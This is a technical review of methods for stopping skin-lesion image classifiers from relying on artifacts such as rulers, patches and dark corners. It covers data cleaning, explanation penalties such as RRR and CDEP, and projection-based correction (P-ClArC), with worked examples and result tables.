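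Rulers and hair are harder to paint over than patches because they look more like parts of a lesion. *SkinGenBench* (Pritam, O and Jain, 2025) tested DullRazor, an older hair-removal program that finds thin dark lines and fills them with nearby colors. Pritam and colleagues trained five types of neural network on 14,116 images, with and without this step. Melanoma sensitivity was 1 to 7 points lower with it in all five, and specificity did not rise in any. When they also varied the brightness, contrast and orientation of the training images, two of the five did slightly better with the cleaned images, so the loss is not consistent. They suggest that DullRazor sometimes erases useful texture, which is plausible because a lesion's pigment network is also a mesh of thin dark lines. They did not test whether cleaning made the neural networks less reliant on rulers.

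### A network that has never seen the artifact

The weakness in Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier appears more starkly with dark corners. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them. Half the images in each set were melanomas. The network could not have learned to link dark corners with melanoma from its training images. Yet it labeled almost every lesion with large dark corners a melanoma, possibly because melanomas tend to be dark.

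Pewton and colleagues compared two corrections. One was to paint over the corners in the test images. The other was to add artificial dark corners to all the training images, either with a hard edge or with a blurred edge like that of real ones. These are the results for the 846 test images with large corners:

| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
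| No corners | Unchanged | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| No corners | Painted over | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged corners added | Unchanged | 96% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Blurred corners added | Unchanged | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Hard-edged corners added | Painted over | 65% | 62% | 0.71 |

Pewton and colleagues prefer adding corners to painting them out, mainly because adding them raised specificity. For large corners, the table does not support this preference. The network trained with blurred corners missed 61% of the melanomas and had a lower AUC than the uncorrected network on painted-over images. Combining the two corrections gave the best AUC. For medium corners, adding blurred ones worked better than painting over (an AUC of 0.70 against 0.66). For small corners, painting over changed almost nothing.

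All of these AUCs are poor. The uncorrected network reached an AUC of 0.88 on validation images without corners, but only 0.65 on test images whose corners were almost too small to see. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the two sets of images, which treating the corners would not fix.

### Adding the artifact to every class

A network may need to see an artifact to learn to ignore it, so developers can insert the artifact at random into both benign and malignant training images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, did this with rulers and black frames, which include dark corners. They also inserted the artifact into every test image and counted how many predictions changed.

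Adding frames to training images worked well in two of three networks. In DenseNet121, the share of changed predictions fell from 25.6% to 0.7% when half of the training images received a frame, and F1 stayed at 88.2%. In a vision transformer, the share fell from 66.6% to 2.1%, and F1 rose slightly. EfficientNet-B2 improved less, and its F1 fell by 3 to 14 points, depending on how many images received frames.

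Rulers initially changed only about 2% of predictions. For the transformer, this share fell from 2.5% to 0.5%, but F1 also fell from 88.9% to 79.9%, too large a drop to fit the abstract's claim of a "negligible increase in the error rate". For DenseNet121, the share fell from 1.9% to 1.0% with no loss of F1. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

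Most of the predictions that changed when they added a ruler went from malignant to benign, even though they had found rulers more often in malignant images (29%) than in benign ones (21%). Winkler and colleagues saw the opposite change in a commercial network. Perhaps some of the pasted rulers covered part of the lesion. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a ruler only causes false alarms.

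### Repainting the skin around the lesion

The method in *CAMEO* (September 2026) replaces the entire background, so nobody has to label each artifact. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute attribution maps for its training images. Repeat this with slight noise added to each image, to see whether the map is stable.
2. Set the maps to zero in the upper-right corner, where HAM10000 images often have a ruler. Combine them and treat the highlighted region as the lesion.
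3. Copy the lesion unchanged onto artificial skin with a realistic texture, in one of six skin tones. Images with unstable maps (about a quarter) get two such copies, and the others get one.
4. Train a new classifier on the originals and the copies, with both classes treated alike.

The researchers trained on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, and tested on 342 more images, half of them melanomas. The new classifier's accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 84.8% for a classifier trained on the originals alone, a difference well within what chance could produce. The AUC was practically the same (0.913 and 0.912). When they placed 150 lesions on six skin tones, the original classifier's diagnosis changed in 19.8% of cases and the new one's in 5.4%. Over five training runs, changing the background lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 8.2 points on average and the new one's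 by 2.1.

The artificial skin needs texture. An earlier version filled the background with a single flat color, and its accuracy fell from 78.7% on normal images to 56.4% on images with a new background. The researchers conclude that the flat color had become a new shortcut. Realistic skin tones mattered much less. On the images with changed backgrounds, accuracy was 81.6% with random textured backgrounds and 81.0% with realistic tones.

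The method paints over any part of a lesion that the outline misses, so the claim that the lesion stays untouched depends on accurate outlines, and these were rough. Their overlap with dermatologists' outlines averaged 0.42 on the Jaccard index and was slightly lower for melanomas than for other lesions. A simple brightness threshold scored 0.55.

Results were less favorable on real images than on artificial backgrounds. On 100 ISIC images of darker skin, again half melanomas, the new classifier was 66% accurate and the original was 64% accurate. A classifier trained on all the HAM10000 training images, without balancing the classes or changing the backgrounds, reached 82%. The paper does not report sensitivity, so the effect on missed melanomas is unknown. Its background tests also changed skin tone and did not insert rulers, so they can't show whether the new classifier had stopped using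 rulers.

### Arguments for and against cleaning

The main argument for cleaning is that it works with any classifier because it changes only the data, as Nauta and colleagues point out. A person can also check a cleaned image for errors by eye, which is much harder to do with a change inside a network.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) argues against cleaning the images and recommends reducing the artifact's influence on the network instead. It cites a warning by Winkler and colleagues that any processing of an image may introduce changes that lead to errors. The outlines in Maron and colleagues' study and the flat backgrounds in *CAMEO* are examples of such changes.

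Cleaning is also difficult when the artifact lies on the lesion. Wegley and colleagues, who made masks of the rulers and ink in ISIC 2019, note that this can happen with ink. Cropping can't remove such ink, and painting over it means inventing part of the lesion that the classifier is supposed to judge.

Most of these methods remove only what someone has noticed. When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast of dark corners that looked plain black, they found faint patterns, probably light leaking from the magnifier. The patched images in Nauta and colleagues' study also differ from the rest in more than the patch. With the patches inpainted, the original classifier's specificity on these images was still 78.8%, compared with 53.7% on benign images that never had a patch. Inpainting alone raised specificity by only about two points in the random-hole test, so something else must make these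 lesions easier to recognize as benign. They may look more harmless, or the classifier may be using other features of the SONIC images.

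## How does penalizing explanations during training work?

Developers can also leave the images unchanged and add an explanation penalty, an extra training loss that grows when the network's explanation gives weight to an artifact. They need masks that show where the artifacts are, but only during training. The trained network takes ordinary images, whereas painting over artifacts in new images requires finding them first.

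The general loss has two parts:

loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The prediction error is the usual penalty for wrong diagnoses. The explanation error measures how far the network's explanation of each prediction is from a target the developer sets, such as zero importance for a patch. λ sets how much the explanation error counts.

Developers normally choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favors a network that uses it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recommends raising λ until the two loss terms are about equal in size. In its tests, a λ ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a much larger one reduced the network to guessing.

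### Right for the Right Reasons: penalizing the gradient

The method of Ross and colleagues, known as RRR, uses the input gradient as its explanation. This is the rate at which the network's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They could have rewarded large gradients on the lesion instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be. So they penalize gradients inside the mask. With two diagnoses, the penalty for one image is

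RRR penalty = Σ [∂(log p(malignant) + log p(benign)) / ∂x]²

where the sum runs over the pixels x inside the mask.

A toy network with two inputs, "lesion" and "patch", computes a malignancy score z = lesion − 3 × patch and a probability of malignancy p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a benign but slightly suspicious mole with a patch beside it, let both inputs be 1. Then z is −2 and p is 0.12, so the network gets the diagnosis right because of the patch. The gradient with respect to the patch is (1 − 2p) times the patch's weight, or 0.76 × (−3) = −2.28, and the penalty is its square, 5.22.

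Now let training shrink the patch's weight from −3 to −0.5. The penalty drops to 0.015, but p rises to 0.62, which is the wrong diagnosis, and the prediction error rises from 0.13 to 0.97. With λ = 1, the total loss still falls from 5.35 to 0.99. To reduce it further, the network has to get better at reading the lesion. (When p is exactly 0.5, the penalty is zero whatever the patch's weight, so the method relies on having many images with different scores.)

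Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with that weight. Since the RRR penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, training needs the derivative of a derivative. This requires computing the input gradient with one backward pass and then differentiating through that pass. Rieger and colleagues estimate that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed.

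### CDEP: penalizing the artifact's part of the score

Rieger and colleagues proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) to avoid this. Contextual decomposition splits the values in every layer into a part β, due to the masked region, and a remainder γ. The two always add up to the true value. At the output, β is the masked region's contribution to the score, and CDEP penalizes its distance from the target:

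CDEP penalty = Σ |β − target|

Suppose the toy network now has two hidden units. A "benign" unit computes 3 × patch − lesion, and a "malignant" unit computes 2 × lesion − patch. Each then passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The malignancy score is the malignant unit minus the benign one. Before the ReLU, the split simply separates the patch terms from the lesion terms. At the ReLU, contextual decomposition applies the function to the patch part alone and assigns the rest of the unit's value to the remainder. With both inputs equal to 1, this gives:

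| | Patch part β | Remainder γ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign unit before ReLU | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Benign unit after ReLU | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Malignant unit before ReLU | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malignant unit after ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Malignancy score | −3 | 2 | −1 |

With a target of zero, the penalty is 3. (In their experiments, Rieger and colleagues also convert the scores to probabilities before comparing them with the target.)

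The calculation uses only the forward pass from image to score. The penalty contains no derivative, so training differentiates it only once, like an ordinary loss. Developers can also freeze the early layers and train only the last few, without computing gradients for the frozen layers.

CDEP sometimes takes more compute than RRR. On a small digit-recognition task with no frozen layers, Rieger and colleagues measured 17.1 seconds per pass through the training data for CDEP, 11.2 for RRR and 4.7 without a penalty. CDEP also used about 50% more memory than RRR. Its advantage appears when most of the network is frozen, as in their skin experiment.

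Both methods work on a simple artificial shortcut. In Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a gray square in one corner indicates the digit during training but is random in the test images. Rieger and colleagues report 60.1% accuracy without a penalty, 97.2% with CDEP and 99.0% with RRR. When they colored the digits instead, so that the shortcut covered the same pixels as the digit, CDEP reached only 31.0% and RRR 0.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Patches are more like the gray square, since they usually lie beside the lesion.

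### The ISIC experiment

Rieger and colleagues tested both penalties on 21,654 images from the ISIC archive, 2,282 of them malignant. They found the patches by dividing each image into segments of similar color and selecting those unlike light skin. They retrained only the final layers of a VGG-16 network, as Nauta and colleagues later did. The loss gave the two classes equal weight to make up for the small number of malignant images.

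They compared four networks, including one trained without any of the patched images. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
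| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

CDEP scored highest in every column, but it beat simply dropping the patched images by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The standard deviations were below 0.006 and 0.012 respectively, so the lead may be real, but there were only three runs. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment. On images without patches, it reports an AUC of 0.93 for the untreated network and 0.95 for CDEP, and an F1 of 0.67 and 0.73. Both accounts show an improvement, but their AUCs for the untreated network differ by 0.06, three times the gain from CDEP.

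The poor result for RRR is weak evidence about gradient penalties in general. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train on only 16 images at a time. They also had to cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to 0.00001, compared with 0.01 for the other networks, because training failed at higher rates, and they couldn't try many other settings. RRR did well in a later comparison of several corrections on the same networks.

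A more serious problem is that the test set contains no melanoma with a patch, so the higher scores on all images don't support Rieger and colleagues' conclusion that the CDEP network generalizes better. The scores also don't prove that it still uses patches, since the network trained without patched images also had an AUC of 0.93 on the full set, probably because the children's moles are easy to recognize as benign. The table doesn't include sensitivity, so it's unclear how many malignant lesions each network missed.

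The penalty also acted only on what the masks covered. In Rieger and colleagues' heatmaps, both the untreated network and the CDEP network appear to have learned to use rulers.

### What happened to the cancers

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, repeated the experiment on the same ISIC data and reported results for malignant and benign images separately. Their network was much smaller, with four convolutional layers. The fourth column gives the balanced accuracy for images without patches.

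| Training | Sensitivity | Specificity, no patch | Average of the two | Specificity, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.6% | 55.9% | 67.8% | 96.5% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 99.0% |
| CDEP | 62.2% | 72.1% | 67.2% | 98.9% |
| Worst-case changes to the patch | 71.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 99.0% |
| Worst-case changes plus gradient penalty | 70.4% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 98.8% |

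Both penalties cut sensitivity by 16 to 17 points. The networks also raised fewer false alarms on benign lesions without patches, but the average of sensitivity and specificity did not improve.

A successful correction should produce some of this trade-off. An uncorrected network can take the absence of a patch as a hint of cancer and flag more of the images without one, both malignant and benign. A network that ignores patches flags fewer of both. Lowering the threshold could then restore the sensitivity but would cause more false alarms. A developer who kept the old threshold, however, would miss about 37% of the malignant lesions instead of 20%.

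Heo and colleagues blame the weak results on a limit of the penalties themselves. A gradient measures only how the score responds to slight changes in the pixels. A network's score could barely react to small changes in a patch or in bare skin, yet be three points lower with the patch than without it. The gradient would be close to zero in every training image, so RRR would hardly penalize the network, although the patch would still decide the diagnosis. Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple statistical model, in which a gradient penalty works everywhere only if the function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

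Their alternative is to change the pixels inside the mask and train the network to give the correct diagnosis anyway. In the most successful version, an algorithm searches for the change to the patch that most harms the network's prediction, within a set limit, and the network trains on the result. The search gets harder as the masked area grows, so they also combined it with the gradient penalty. The combination had the best average in the table and lost 9 points of sensitivity instead of 16 or 17.

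### Can the explanation change without the network?

Anders and colleagues raise a more general objection, citing work in which researchers manipulated networks to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions. A penalty that improves the map therefore does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the artifact.

This can matter even when nobody manipulates the network on purpose, because training lowers the loss by any available route. In the toy network for CDEP, suppose training cuts the patch's weight in the benign unit from 3 to 0. The patch part of the score is then zero, and so is the penalty. But the patch still suppresses the malignant unit, so the malignancy score is 1 with the patch and 2 without it. Contextual decomposition misses this suppression because the ReLU turns the patch's negative part into zero.

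Some evidence of this comes from real networks. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ISIC 2019 with several penalties and measured how strongly three kinds of attribution map highlighted the patches. One kind came from LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Patch in input gradients | Patch in Grad-CAM | Patch in LIME |
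|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| RRR | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR using Grad-CAM maps | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |

CDEP almost eliminated the network's attention to patches as measured by Grad-CAM, but slightly increased it as measured by LIME. RRR with Grad-CAM maps did best, and attention to patches also fell in the two kinds of map it had not trained on. However, its LIME score for patches was more than half that of the untreated network. None of the penalties raised ordinary test accuracy.

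Friedrich and colleagues also tested the methods with arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST. CDEP raised accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so most of its benefit there did not depend on masking the gray square. RRR's gains were 19.9 and 3.3 points respectively, as expected if the mask matters.

Better-looking heatmaps cannot answer the objection, because it is about explanations themselves. The most direct answer would be to repeat Nauta and colleagues' tests on the corrected network, inserting patches into images of melanomas and removing them from benign images. Training another network with arbitrary masks would show whether the penalty works for the intended reason.

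*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* describes one of these tests. The researchers trained a network on ISIC images, then trained it for one more pass with feedback masks that marked the patches as irrelevant in 292 images, 1.5% of the training set. The uncorrected network was more accurate on the original test images. After the researchers removed the patches from those images, the corrected network was more accurate, and the uncorrected one labeled half of the benign lesions malignant. This is good evidence that the correction changed the predictions with few masks. But the test concerns false alarms, and none of these ISIC experiments inserted patches into melanoma images.

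### Penalizing named concepts

Masks work only for artifacts with a clear outline, and drawing them is tedious. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, let a person reject a named concept, such as "dark corners", for the whole dataset at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute Grad-CAM maps for a sample of training images and cluster them, using a variant of SpRAy. A person looks at the clusters and names the artifacts.
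2. For each artifact, compute a concept activation vector from 70 images with it and 70 without. Do the same for 12 clinical signs from a dermatology dataset.
3. Score each image by its position along each of these directions, and replace the network's last layer with a small one that sees only these scores.
4. Have a person mark the concepts that should not matter, and train with an RRR penalty on the gradient with respect to their scores.

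The clusters for ISIC 2019 and 2020 suggested that a ResNet-50 often relied on dark corners, hairs and air bubbles under the lens when it predicted melanoma, and on dark borders or rulers when it predicted a benign lesion.

To test the correction, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm from 3,576 ISIC images, in five sets with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions. In each set, every training image of one class has a particular artifact. This link does not hold in the test images, so a network that relies on the artifact does badly. The table gives accuracy over five training runs, with standard deviations.

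| Artifact and class in training | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no penalty | Concept scores with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 ± 0.8% | 59.4 ± 0.9% | 83.2 ± 2.5% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 ± 2.1% | 73.4 ± 1.6% | 75.9 ± 1.4% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 ± 6.3% | 77.9 ± 5.3% | 80.4 ± 6.8% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3 ± 2.1% | 64.3 ± 2.7% | 74.9 ± 1.5% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 ± 0.7% | 60.4 ± 1.0% | 62.2 ± 0.6% |

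The middle column separates the effect of the penalty from that of the change of layer. Concept scores alone did almost nothing, so the gains came from the penalty. The gain for dark corners was large and came from melanomas, where accuracy rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. Since the classes are balanced, the overall figures imply that accuracy on benign lesions fell from roughly 98% to 81%, which is still a worthwhile trade-off. The 2.5-point gain for rulers is well within the variation between runs. ConfDerm has no set for colored patches or ink.

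These tests are harsher than real data, where an artifact rarely appears in every image of a class. But unlike the ISIC experiments with patches, they include melanomas for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The results also depend on the replacement layer. On the dark-corner set, the same penalty gave 83.2% with the layer that Yan and colleagues chose and 83.1% with a small two-layer network, but only 47.1% with a simple weighted sum, which is worse than guessing. A rejected concept can also still affect the prediction through other concepts. If the direction for "pigmentation" partly overlaps with the one for "dark corners", dark corners will change the pigmentation score, which is not penalized.

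The method doesn't require an outline of the concept, so it can also target features spread over the whole image. Yan and colleagues rejected "dark skin" as a concept in a network trained on one collection of clinical photographs and tested it on another. The AUC for the darkest skin types rose from 0.579 to 0.600, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.018. Other methods directly penalize an artifact direction inside the network, without replacing its last layer.

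## How does projecting out an artifact direction work?

Developers can also correct a network after training it, without changing its weights. They estimate an artifact direction, which points in activation space from images without the artifact to images with it. They then insert a step between two layers to set every image's position along this direction to the same value, so the later layers can't use it to tell whether the image had the artifact. This requires only a set of images with the artifact and a set without it, not masks.

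Anders and colleagues introduced this method as projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. *Class Artifact Compensation*, an overview by Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where much of the work took place, lists three related methods. One applies the projection only under certain conditions, and the other two retrain the network.

### Estimating the direction

To estimate a patch direction, developers run images with and without patches through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations. In *From Hope to Safety* (2023), Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues took both sets of images from the same class. For patches, this means comparing nevi that have a patch with nevi that don't. If the patch-free set also contained melanomas, the direction would point partly from melanoma to nevus, and projecting it out would remove diagnostic information.

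There are two common ways to get a direction from these activations. The older one is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights w as the direction. A support vector machine, the usual choice, looks for the w and b that minimize

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)) + λ‖w‖

Here a is an image's activations, t is 1 for images with the artifact and −1 for images without it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. An image adds nothing to the sum if it is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it.

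The newer way is to measure how each activation varies with the presence of the artifact. With t now 1 or 0, and bars for averages over all the images, the signal direction is

v ∝ Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

This is the covariance between the activations and the label, up to a constant factor. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it the pattern, and prove that it reduces to something simpler. Let μ₊ be the average activations of the n₊ images with the artifact, and μ₋ the average of the n₋ images without it. Each image with the artifact has t − t̄ = n₋/n, and each image without it has t − t̄ = −n₊/n. The sum is therefore

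n₊(μ₊ − ā)(n₋/n) − n₋(μ₋ − ā)(n₊/n) = (n₊n₋/n)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The signal direction runs from the average of one group to the average of the other. Computing it requires no training or tuning.

### Why the best separating direction can miss the artifact

Classifier weights have a similar formula in linear discriminant analysis, a classic method for separating two groups. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives it as

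w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The inverse of C makes the difference. It reduces the weight of directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons, because that variation makes the groups harder to separate.

Suppose a layer has two channels that both respond to image brightness. A patch raises the first channel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true patch direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that brightness has a variance of 1 and that independent noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each channel. The within-group covariance matrix C then has 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and w is proportional to (1.25, −1).

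The classifier subtracts the second channel because doing so cancels most of the brightness. This makes it a better patch detector: along w the group averages are 1.49 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.89 along (1, 0). But w points 39 degrees away from the change that a patch causes, since a patch never lowers the second channel. (Multiplying w by C recovers the signal direction, so developers can convert a classifier they already have.)

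Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If the values in one channel become ten times larger, so does the artifact's effect on that channel, but a classifier can give the same output with a tenth of the weight there. Suppose a patch raises both channels by 1 and the classifier weights them equally. After the first channel is scaled up, the patch moves images by (10, 1), while the weights point along (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from the patch's direction. Pahde and colleagues prove this for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Rescaling the channels first helps, but they note that researchers often skip this step.

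The choice of direction also affects what projection removes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that after the signal direction is projected out, no linear classifier can detect the artifact from the activations. Projecting out the classifier's weight vector disables only that classifier, and another linear classifier can still detect the artifact. The result covers only linear information, so the network's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still use the artifact.

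### Testing the alignment

Dreyer and colleagues tested how well each kind of direction matches the change that an artifact really causes. They worked with artifacts that they could add to any image:

1. Run an image through the network with and without the artifact, and subtract the two lists of activations. The difference is the artifact's true effect on that image.
2. Average this difference over all the images.
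3. Compute the cosine similarity between the average and the estimated direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In a VGG-16 network, the signal direction scored over 90%, while the directions from four kinds of linear classifier scored less than 60%. This held for ISIC 2019, X-rays of children's hands, and ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar trend.

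Dreyer and colleagues made attribution heatmaps of the pixels that moved an image along each direction. On all three datasets, the heatmaps for good and bad directions highlighted the artifact about equally well, so a heatmap that highlights a patch is weak evidence that the direction is right.

The artifact in the ISIC images was a text message hidden in the last bits of the pixel values, which is barely visible to people. It covers the whole image and takes much the same form each time, whereas real patches differ in color, size and position. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, worked with patches and ink from ISIC 2019. They cut these out of real images and pasted them onto others. They estimated directions both from 1,000 such pairs and from ordinary dataset images with and without the artifact. The supplement to *Reactive Model Correction* gives these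 alignments:

| Artifact and network | Signal, pasted pairs | Classifier, pasted pairs | Signal, dataset images | Classifier, dataset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Patch, VGG-16 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Patch, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ink, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Ink, VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
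| Ink, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 90% because they are averages of the cosines for individual images, which Dreyer and colleagues also found to be lower than the cosine with the average change. The ranking of the methods is mostly the same, but in EfficientNet-B0 neither direction computed from dataset images aligned much with the change caused by pasting in the artifact.

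Pasted pairs probably did better because the two images in a pair differ only in the artifact. A direction computed from dataset images with and without the artifact also includes any other differences between the two groups, such as the camera. The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, since the "true" change also came from pasting.

Classifiers are still better for detecting an artifact. Bareeva and colleagues trained support vector machines to detect patches from the three networks' activations, and these classified 96 to 100% of held-out images correctly. But in the table, no classifier direction for patches has an alignment above 0.24.

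### From a direction to a correction

P-ClArC needs the direction v and a reference point z. Developers scale v to length one and set z to the average activations of images without the artifact. For an image with activations a, the aim is to find new activations p that have the same position along v as z but otherwise differ from a as little as possible:

minimize ‖p − a‖² subject to vᵀ(p − z) = 0

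The product vᵀ(p − z) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the distance from z to p measured along v. The shortest way to make it zero is to move straight along v, so p = a − cv for some number c. Putting this into the condition gives vᵀ(a − z) − c = 0, because vᵀv = 1. So c = vᵀ(a − z), and the corrected activations are

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The later layers then receive h(a) instead of a. If the next step is a weighted sum w·a + b, developers can build the correction into it by replacing w with w − (w·v)v and b with b + (w·v)(v·z).

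Projection can also add some of the artifact's signal to an image that had less than the average, because an image whose position along v is lower than z's moves up to it. Dreyer and colleagues observed this on ImageNet. After they projected out a timestamp, one network became better at recognizing objects such as digital clocks, which share features with timestamps.

For several artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and require that Vᵀ(p − z) = 0. The same derivation gives

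h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where z is now the average over images that contain none of the artifacts. The term (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. Let the patch direction be (1, 0, 0), the ruler direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a − z = (1, 0, 2). Computing the two corrections separately and subtracting both would give (−0.36, −0.48, 2), which overshoots because the directions share a component. The full formula gives (0, 0, 2), leaving only the part that is perpendicular to both.

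### A worked example

Take a network whose chosen layer has two numbers, a1 and a2, and whose later layers compute

nevus score = a1 + a2 + 0.5

A positive score means "nevus" and a negative one means "melanoma". The network has learned to associate patches with nevi. A patch raises a1, so v = (1, 0). Let z = (0, 0).

A melanoma without a patch has activations (0, −1) and a score of −0.5, which is correct. With a patch beside it, the same melanoma moves to (3, −1). Its score is now 2.5, so the network calls it a nevus. For the projection, vᵀ(a − z) = 3, and

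h(a) = (3, −1) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, −1)

The score is again −0.5, and the network detects the melanoma. The image without the patch already had a1 = 0, so projection leaves it unchanged.

Now suppose the developers had estimated the direction as (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one. Projection would move the patched melanoma to (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 1.9, so the classifier would still mislabel it as a nevus. Without the patch, the corrected score would be −0.62, so the patch would still raise the score by 2.52, or 84% of its original effect. If the estimate were instead (0.8, 0.6), which has the same cosine similarity, the patch would lower the score by 0.36. Developers therefore can't determine from cosine similarity alone how much of the artifact's influence remains, because that also depends on how the later layers use what is left.

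### Two assumptions

The correction works perfectly in the first version of the example because of two assumptions:

- Adding the artifact to an image moves its activations along v.
- Everything else the network encodes lies perpendicular to v.

The first assumption requires the move to have the same direction for every image, but its size can vary because projection completely removes a move of any size along that direction. For real patches, this assumption is at best roughly true. The signal direction from pasted pairs is the average change over those pairs, so it should be close to the best single direction available, but its average cosine with the changes in individual images was only 0.41 to 0.59 for patches. At a cosine of 0.59, projection leaves about 81% of the length of an image's change. Some of these remainders may not affect the later layers, but they point in different directions,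 so a single projection can't remove them all.

Anders and colleagues call the second assumption strong. If it held, all images without the artifact would have the same position along v, and projection would not change them. Bareeva and colleagues tested this in a ResNet-18 network trained on ISIC 2019, using 500 random clean images and a third artifact, a bright reflection of the light source. The clean images varied considerably along the reflection direction, and some with pale skin or white patches of skin scored high on it. These features may matter for the diagnosis. The directions for the patch, ink and reflection artifacts also overlapped with the average directions of the diagnoses. Projection therefore changes clean images too, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis.

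### The test on ISIC 2019

Anders and colleagues tried P-ClArC on a VGG-16 network that they had trained on ordinary photographs and then on ISIC 2019. The network reached 82.15% accuracy on the held-out tenth of the images. They estimated the patch direction with a support vector machine, before the alignment tests had shown that this approach was weak.

They first added the patch direction to the activations of the training images to imitate the effect of a patch. Then they applied the projection. They did this separately at the input (layer 0) and at layers 4 and 10. The table gives the average probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis and to "nevus".

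| Layer | Correct diagnosis: original | Direction added | Then projected | Nevus: original | Direction added | Then projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 10, adding the direction cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11, and the network labeled almost everything a nevus. At layer 4, projection restored the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. (The two sets of averages can't cover the same images. About half of the images are nevi, so a nevus probability of 0.94 over all of them would put the correct diagnosis at 0.45 or more. The averages for the correct diagnosis presumably leave out the nevi or give each diagnosis equal weight.)

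#### Why the layer matters

At the input layer, the activations are the image's pixels, and a patch can change any of them depending on its position and color, so no single direction represents a patch. Adding the estimated direction there disrupted the network and lowered the nevus probability to zero, whereas a patch should raise it. Deeper layers respond to a patch in much the same way wherever it lies, so one direction can represent it better.

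Layer 10 also gave better results in the heatmaps. At layer 4, the direction responded partly to the mole, and projecting it out sometimes made the network rely less on the mole. At layer 10, the direction responded mainly to the patch, and the network relied more on the mole after the direction was projected out.

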